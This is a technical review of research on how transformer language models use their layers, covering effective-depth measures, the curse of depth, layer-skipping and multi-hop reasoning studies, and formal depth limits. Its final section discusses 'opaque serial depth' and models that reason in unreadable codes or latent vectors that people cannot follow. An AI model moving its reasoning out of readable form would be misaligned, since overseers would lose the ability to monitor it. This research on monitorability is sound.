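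In the Qwen2.5 models, each additional layer lengthened the middle phase by 0.89 layers and the early phase by 0.11, and did not lengthen the late phase. Most of the extra depth therefore went into narrowing down the candidates. The geometry is consistent with averaging within a group, but also with the middle layers narrowing the candidates in a sequence of dependent steps.

### A similarity-based effective depth

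To calculate their effective depth, Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of text through each model and compared the residual stream at every pair of layers with the similarity score CKA, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ(k) is the average CKA of layers that are k apart in a model with L layers, then

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. The factor 1 − k/L accounts for the smaller number of pairs at larger distances. As a result, D is simply 1 divided by the average CKA over all L × L pairs, with each layer also paired with itself. If all layers are identical, D is 1, and if they are all unrelated, D is L.

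The warning against reading a low D as a sign of unused layers is based on a simple calculation. Suppose every layer writes an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others, and ignore the initial embedding. The stream after layer i contains i updates, and the stream after a later layer j contains those same updates plus j − i new ones. Gahtan and colleagues show that the CKA of the two streams is i/j.

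With three layers, the similarities are 1/2 for layers 1 and 2, 1/3 for layers 1 and 3, and 2/3 for layers 2 and 3. These add up to 1.5. Counting each pair in both directions gives 3, and the three layers paired with themselves add another 3. The average over nine pairs is therefore 6/9, and D is 1.5. For L layers, the same calculation gives

D = 2L/(L + 1)

which is always less than 2. A 64-layer model in which every layer contributed something entirely new would have an effective depth of 1.97.

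Gahtan and colleagues use 2L/(L + 1) as a reference value. Of the 16 language models they measured, 15 fell below it, by 21–44%.

| Model | Layers | Effective depth D | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 |

Gemma-3-12B was the only model that did not fall below the reference, but it did when Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token's vector to the same length. The other models fell below it mainly because their updates were correlated, not because the updates differed in size.

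This result need not contradict the weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found, because layers can respond to the same differences between texts and still write in different directions. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so if one layer writes a signal in one set of dimensions and the next layer writes the same signal in another, the two updates have a CKA of 1 even though they are orthogonal. Gahtan and colleagues also averaged the stream over all tokens in a passage, while Liu and colleagues compared updates token by token.

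Much of the low effective depth comes from the architecture. Llama-3.1-8B had a value of about 1.1 with random weights, which rose with training, while Qwen3.5-2B's value fell from about 1.5 with random weights to 1.08 after training. These results do not suggest that a low value is a defect. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the models with the lowest effective depth relative to their number of layers scored highest on MMLU, although they were also larger and generally deeper.

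### Residual-stream growth and the curse of depth

With pre-normalisation, a layer's update doesn't automatically grow with the stream. By De and Smith's estimate for untrained image networks, the stream is about √ℓ long after ℓ independent updates of length 1. The next update is then 1/√ℓ as long as the stream, which is 50% after four layers and 18% after 32.

Training can counteract this. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that a late layer needs an update of length about √ℓ to overwrite what the stream already contains, which favors larger updates in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer. An update orthogonal to the stream would therefore be about 30% as long as the stream at every depth, so late updates would be no smaller relative to the stream than early ones. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth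 in LLMs* (2026) found a pattern closer to the simple calculation in models with 16 and 32 layers, where the variance of the stream grew substantially with depth while that of the attention and MLP outputs grew only moderately.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this growth makes nearly half the layers of modern language models less effective than they should be. They found that deleting late layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models did little harm, and that these layers barely changed the direction of the residual stream. In BERT-Large, which normalises after each addition, deleting late layers did more harm than deleting early ones.

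BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. These two models showed the same contrast, which is their best evidence that pre-normalisation is responsible. The similarity of successive states is less informative. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers changed the stream by an angular distance of less than 0.2, but 0.2 on their scale is 36 degrees. Even if all layers made orthogonal updates of equal size, the 19th would turn the stream by only 13 degrees.

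Sun, Song and colleagues explain the weak late layers by the effect in Everett's formulas, where normalisation shrinks an update's Jacobian as the stream grows. The larger the stream's standard deviation σ, the closer a layer comes to passing its input through unchanged. They say the variance grows exponentially, but their proof gives this only as an upper limit, and the lower limit is linear growth. In their formula, each layer multiplies the variance by a factor of the form 1 + 1/σ. With the constants set to 1, the variance grows only as roughly the square of the depth.

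They also show Jacobians from Llama2-7B that look closer to the identity in later layers. But they averaged these matrices over tokens, which cancels effects whose sign varies between tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts didn't rely on such an average, and found that the update's Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.6 times the identity even in late layers, so those layers still change their input substantially.

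As a remedy, Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. It lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71 and the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50. In a 130-million-parameter model, it reduced the variance in the final layer from about 175 to 25 and made deleting late layers more harmful.

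The reason for these gains is uncertain, because before training LayerNorm Scaling should make late updates even smaller relative to the stream. If an update shrinks in proportion to its input, the 32nd update has a length of 0.18, and the 31 earlier ones add up to a stream of length 2.0. The ratio is 0.09, half of what it would be without scaling. Training would have to enlarge the late layers' weights to reverse this. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers and did not discernibly improve the use of depth. In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. The method may therefore improve training without making models rely on longer compositions.

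## Tasks that need several steps of reasoning

Problems with a known number of steps offer a more direct test of whether a model uses long compositions of layers. For example, to name the spouse of a book's author, a model might first find the author and then look up the spouse. A transformer has no loops, so within one forward pass (a single run through the layers, which produces one token) each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the model composes the two steps, the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first, and the model should use more layers for questions with more steps.

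These tests measure depth by layer number, which sets only an upper limit on path length. An answer that first appears in layer 40 may have come through only three updates, with the signal skipping the other 37 layers. If the tests find no deeper computation for harder problems, that result is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorised the answer, reached it by association or computed several steps in parallel.

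### The two halves of Llama 3.1

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts ran such tests mainly on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Many of their measurements use only ten random GSM8K problems.

Csordás and colleagues first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The updates changed direction at about the same depth. Through most of the first half they pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that layers were erasing information. In the second half they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that a layer that erases old features while writing new ones would look the same as one that only erases.

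Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its normal length. For adjacent layers, this is the normalised two-layer component that Kim and Lim measured. They took the maximum over tokens and prompts instead of the average, in case some layers matter only occasionally. Even by this measure, layers in the second half influenced the layers after them much less than layers in the first half did. Yet skipping a second-half layer changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping a first-half layer, so the second-half layers are important to the output even though later layers hardly build on their updates.

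In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Apart from a few at the very top, layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on computation at those later positions. They conclude that these layers adjust the probabilities for the current token and do not produce intermediate results for later use. The logit lens predictions began to approach the final ones at about the same depth, which supports this conclusion.

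Part of the contrast comes from the architecture. The output of layer 10 at one position can reach later positions through any of the 70 layers above it, while the output of layer 70 has only ten. But the number of remaining layers falls gradually with depth, so it doesn't explain a sharp change near the middle.

Some layers did build directly on others. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, they found a few strong effects, some between layers far apart. A chain of dependent steps can therefore skip many layers, and tests of only neighbouring layers would miss it.

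Tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on the smaller Qwen 3 models gave similar results, though the effect was weaker in Qwen. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to gather information without using one another's results from earlier positions, and a layer around the fortieth then combined much of that information. The later layers also changed the residual stream more than the early ones did.

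### Later steps and harder problems

To find out when a model stops using a token, Csordás and colleagues replaced the residual stream at that token in one layer with an average, uninformative vector, a method they call residual erasure. If erasing a number at a given layer doesn't change the answer, the model has already moved the information elsewhere or finished using it. When Llama 3.1 8B was given an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, including those needed only for later steps. If the model had solved the steps in order, the later numbers should have mattered for longer. The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, but the second half of the network still showed little sign of useful computation.

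For larger comparisons, they calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

d = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. In a four-layer model, e_l values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from the first layer to the last, give a score of 2, and the reverse order gives 3. The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of facts a question combines on MQuAKE, where each question combines two to four.

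Each level of difficulty had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small increase. The score also misses much of what it is supposed to detect. If the model performs the last step of a problem at the position that predicts the answer, the result affects that prediction but may have little effect on later positions, so late layers could carry out this step without raising the score.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict each layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. They tested only this pair, and the layers that match best do not necessarily match closely. Any computation that only the larger model performs would appear as error in the maps' predictions.

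The extra layers are still useful. Across 132 language models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width.

Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic all used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in a model that applies the same layers repeatedly and in models trained to predict only the answers. But fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic changed only how it processed the last one or two tokens before the answer. The comparison rests on visual inspection of a few examples, but it suggests that the architecture allows depth to vary with the problem and that ordinary pretraining may not encourage this.

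### Model size and reasoning training

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) derives numerical measures of effective depth from some of these tests. One is the layer at which updates stop opposing the residual stream and start strengthening it, divided by the total number of layers. The paper compares this ratio in ordinary Qwen2.5 models, trained to follow instructions, and in versions trained on long written solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a high-school mathematics contest.

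| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, instruction | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5B, reasoning | 28 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 7B, instruction | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7B, reasoning | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 14B, instruction | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 14B, reasoning | 48 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 32B, instruction | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 32B, reasoning | 64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

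The ratio of effective layers to total layers stays within a fairly narrow range as models grow, so the number of effective layers rises roughly in proportion to depth. Reasoning training did not consistently increase this ratio. Hu and colleagues conclude that models with this training reason better because they write longer solutions, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

They also conclude that models do not use more depth for harder tasks. The instruction models' ratios were 0.04 to 0.14 higher on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but they did not rise further on AIME24, which is much harder than GSM8K. The tasks also differ in subject and format, so even the increase on GSM8K may have little to do with difficulty.

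The size of these ratios depends heavily on how effective depth is measured. For the base version of Qwen2.5 32B on HellaSwag, the ratio is 0.69 when measured by the change in update direction, and 0.97 when effective depth is the first layer at which the logit lens shares more than 30% of its top five tokens with the final prediction. A third measure puts the effective depth of the 1.5B reasoning model at layer 1 on GSM8K, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. The ratios are therefore better suited to comparing models than to counting the layers a model needs.

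### Easy and hard tokens

Averages over a whole answer can hide differences between its tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to find the layer at which a model's final prediction first becomes its top-ranked token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened around layer 5 of 32 for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

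This difference may reflect how common the words are rather than how many steps they require. Over 75% of the top predictions after Pythia's first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. If the model's default guess is "the", it will be right early whenever the next word is "the". About 80% of these early guesses changed by the last layer, so the later layers were needed to separate the right guesses from the wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained their own versions of the lens with less weight on frequent tokens, so the lens itself is probably not responsible.

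They also found two stages in multiple-choice questions. Pythia first moved the valid options, such as A to D, to the top of its ranking and later chose between them. To test this without the lens, they replaced the stream in an MMLU question with the stream from a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the transition between the stages. This is good evidence that the set of possible answers is in place before the model chooses one, although each stage could use a short path.

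In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) locate most of the composition in the middle layers. They used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA pattern with different words. They trained a classifier to recognise patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. It worked best on the updates from middle layers. The words themselves were harder to identify at about the same depth, so these layers appear to represent the pattern more than the words.

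Zhang and colleagues also scored attention heads on ten GSM8K problems, using a synergy-based measure like that of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. Removing the highest-scoring heads from Gemma3-12B reduced its accuracy more than removing random heads did, so these heads matter for the task, though they may not build on one another. A middle stage that forms abstract patterns is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' account, in which layers build on earlier results mostly before the second half of the network.

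### Family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues controlled difficulty more closely in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They wrote short stories about family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and asked the model how the last person was related to the first. The stories linked two to ten relations, and every answer was a single token, so the model had to finish the computation in one forward pass.

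In most of the smaller pretrained models, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens at the same depth for easy and hard stories. In four larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they appeared several layers earlier for the easier stories. This is some evidence of adaptive depth, but uncertainty could produce the same pattern. If a model's predictions are less certain for longer stories, the correct word may take more layers to become the top prediction, even if the model goes through no additional reasoning steps.

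Curth and colleagues also traced when information about a relation moved through the text of a story. They changed the relation, then restored its original representation at a single layer and position. In longer stories, the information generally left its original position in earlier layers. It also tended to reach the final position earlier in longer stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, but not in those with more varied relations. The model may start combining information sooner when it has more to combine, which a search for later computation would miss.

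Fine-tuning produced clearer differences. Curth and colleagues taught GPT-2 and Pythia models the task with 1,000 stories, using two training methods. When they changed all the weights, correct answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, especially in larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the answers appeared at about the same depth for every story length. But tracing information between positions showed that models trained either way used more layers for longer stories.

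The fully trained models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations than on the lengths they had trained on. The other models avoided both problems. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models may already have used all their depth on the shorter stories, and that the need to predict ordinary text limits how many layers a model can devote to one task. Both suggestions fit Csordás and colleagues' results with small arithmetic models.

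### Looking up facts in sequence

The clearest evidence that models carry out reasoning steps in successive layers comes from models trained to answer multi-step questions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The questions had two, three or four hops, and the test questions combined facts in ways that no training question had.

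The models reached 100% accuracy at every number of hops, but needed far more training examples for longer chains. Two-hop questions required no more than 20,000 examples, three-hop questions about ten times as many, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. With fifty times as many, four-hop accuracy was still 6.3%. With 20 possible relations at each step, the number of combinations grows from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the original amount of data was enough for four hops.

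In the trained four-hop model, the intermediate people appeared in order from earlier to later layers. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and Yao and colleagues proved a lower bound suggesting that step-by-step lookup of this kind can't avoid such growth. These models therefore rely on a longer composition of layers when the problem has more hops.

Pretrained models behave less regularly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined MQuAKE questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B answered correctly. The researchers copied the residual stream from one layer into a separate prompt and checked which people or places the model then named. On two-hop questions, the intermediate answer became readable before the final one, as composition predicts. On four-hop questions in Llama3-8B, the final answer became readable before the first intermediate answer.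 On average, the final answer was first readable at the last token around layer 4.2, and the first intermediate answer was first readable at the token naming the subject around layer 5.6.

These results suggest that early layers retrieve many associated facts at once and later attention layers select among them. For instance, the wording of a question about an official language might make "English" a likely answer before the model has identified the country. A later calculation may still confirm that early answer, and the model may not start using an answer at the first layer where it is readable. Still, these results make the number of hops a poor predictor of the number of steps a pretrained model takes.

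Some models can hardly combine two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. On two-hop questions about birth years, 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50% when the prompt contained no unrelated text, and every other model scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger transformers' advantage. If a model doesn't combine the facts, we shouldn't expect its effective depth to rise with the number of hops.

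### What shallow transformers can't compute

Formal results establish how many layers some tasks require, whatever the training. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, studied the task that induction heads perform, which is to output the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this for every sequence of length n only if

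h × m × p ≥ c × n

where h is the number of attention heads, m the size of their vectors, p the number of bits per number and c a constant. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector size, with a precision that grows as the logarithm of n.

The proof treats the transformer as a way to send a message. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. If only Alice can send messages and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, she has to send at least k bits. The proof combines their inputs into one sequence. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct output is the bit after the earlier question mark, which is the one Bob wants.

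In a one-layer model, each head outputs a weighted average over tokens, and Alice's share of that average doesn't depend on Bob's tokens. She can therefore summarise her share for each head as one vector and one total weight. Sending these summaries takes about h × m × p bits, and Bob can add his own share to compute the answer. If the model always answers correctly, the message must contain at least k bits, so h × m × p has to grow with the length of the sequence. With two layers, the first layer can copy each of Bob's tokens to the position of the bit that follows it. Alice's share then depends on Bob's tokens, so the argument no longer applies.

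The bound barely constrains models of ordinary size. For a layer with 12 heads (h), vectors of 768 numbers (m) and 16 bits per number (p), h × m × p is about 147,000, far more than a text of 1,000 tokens would require unless the constant is large. One-layer language models still don't form induction heads, so trained models can do less than the theorem allows.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a similar limit on function composition for one layer when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this kind of result to any fixed number of layers without unproved assumptions. It shows that L layers can't compose a certain sequence of L functions if h × m × p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). For the layer just described, even the one-layer case applies only to inputs of more than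 10⁸² tokens. The theorem proves that depth matters in principle, but it sets no practical limit on existing models.

More steps in a problem don't always require as many more layers. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky extended the induction task to k successive jumps. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a", and that "b" leads to the "c" after the "b" before it. One jump therefore gives "b" and two give "c". They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough:

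| Jumps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A transformer can do this by repeatedly doubling the length of the jumps. Once every position holds the result of one jump, the next layer can combine pairs of these into jumps of two, and the layer after that can combine those into jumps of four. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computing, no transformer of modest size can do much better. Sanford and colleagues found the same doubling when they trained small transformers. Four layers handled up to four jumps, five handled up to eight, and six handled up to sixteen. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results in the proof, so training can produce a network that uses nearly all its layers in succession.

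This method works because the prompt contains every link, so all positions can prepare jumps at the same time. In the task Yao and colleagues studied, the facts are stored in the weights, and a layer can look up the next fact only once it has the right person. Preparing double jumps would require stored answers for all 400 pairs of relations. This may explain why the number of layers their models needed grew linearly with the number of hops.

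The theorems also affect how to read a flat depth score. If a model combined steps by doubling, going from two hops to four would take just one more layer. In an 80-layer model, 20 examples per level could easily be too few to detect that extra layer. A lower bound on depth is evidence about a trained model only when the model succeeds at the task. A model that solves the induction task and is small enough for the one-layer bound to apply must use at least two layers in succession, but having 80 layers available doesn't show how many it uses.

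### Depth across written tokens

All these limits apply to a single forward pass. When a model writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, each new token returns to the first layer as an embedding, and the whole network can process it again. Reading a long prompt doesn't have this effect, because attention passes a layer's result only to higher layers at later positions. A chain of updates through the prompt therefore can't be longer than the number of layers.

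Suppose an 80-layer model writes 100 tokens, and the computation for each goes through ten of the layers. No forward pass uses a path longer than ten, but a chain that runs through all the tokens can include 1,000 updates. The written tokens carry little information between passes, at most 17 bits each with a vocabulary of 128,000. Later passes can also read richer vectors from earlier positions, but only a written token can carry a result back to the first layer.

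For some problems, writing out intermediate steps is less efficient than using more layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow k jumps unless it is very large. Sixteen jumps take six layers in one pass, or at least sixteen written tokens in a small one-layer model. Csordás and colleagues add that a model learns to write out steps mainly where its training text includes them, and people rarely write out every arithmetic operation.

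Even in an ordinary answer, the remaining tokens can become easier to predict once the model has written the first ones. Gupta and colleagues found that when Pythia-6.9B recalled facts with three-token answers, the first token became the top choice around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. After writing "New York", for example, a model needs little further computation to predict "City".

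*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the greatest depth of computation between two points where a person could read the intermediate result. For an ordinary transformer, these points include the tokens it writes. Opaque serial depth measures how much serial computation an architecture allows between these points, whereas effective path length concerns how much a trained model uses.

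A model's opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses models that reason in short codes with no meaning in ordinary language, and models such as COCONUT that feed internal vectors back into the network. Under one possible definition, small, discrete codes count as readable, so the first kind of model would have a low opaque depth and the second a high one, although a person might be unable to follow either.

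Written reasoning also weakens some of the evidence that models don't adapt their depth. A solution to a hard GSM8K or MATH problem may contain more steps, each as easy as a step in a simpler problem. The model could then use the same depth for each token while the whole computation got longer. The family stories avoid this issue because the model must answer immediately.
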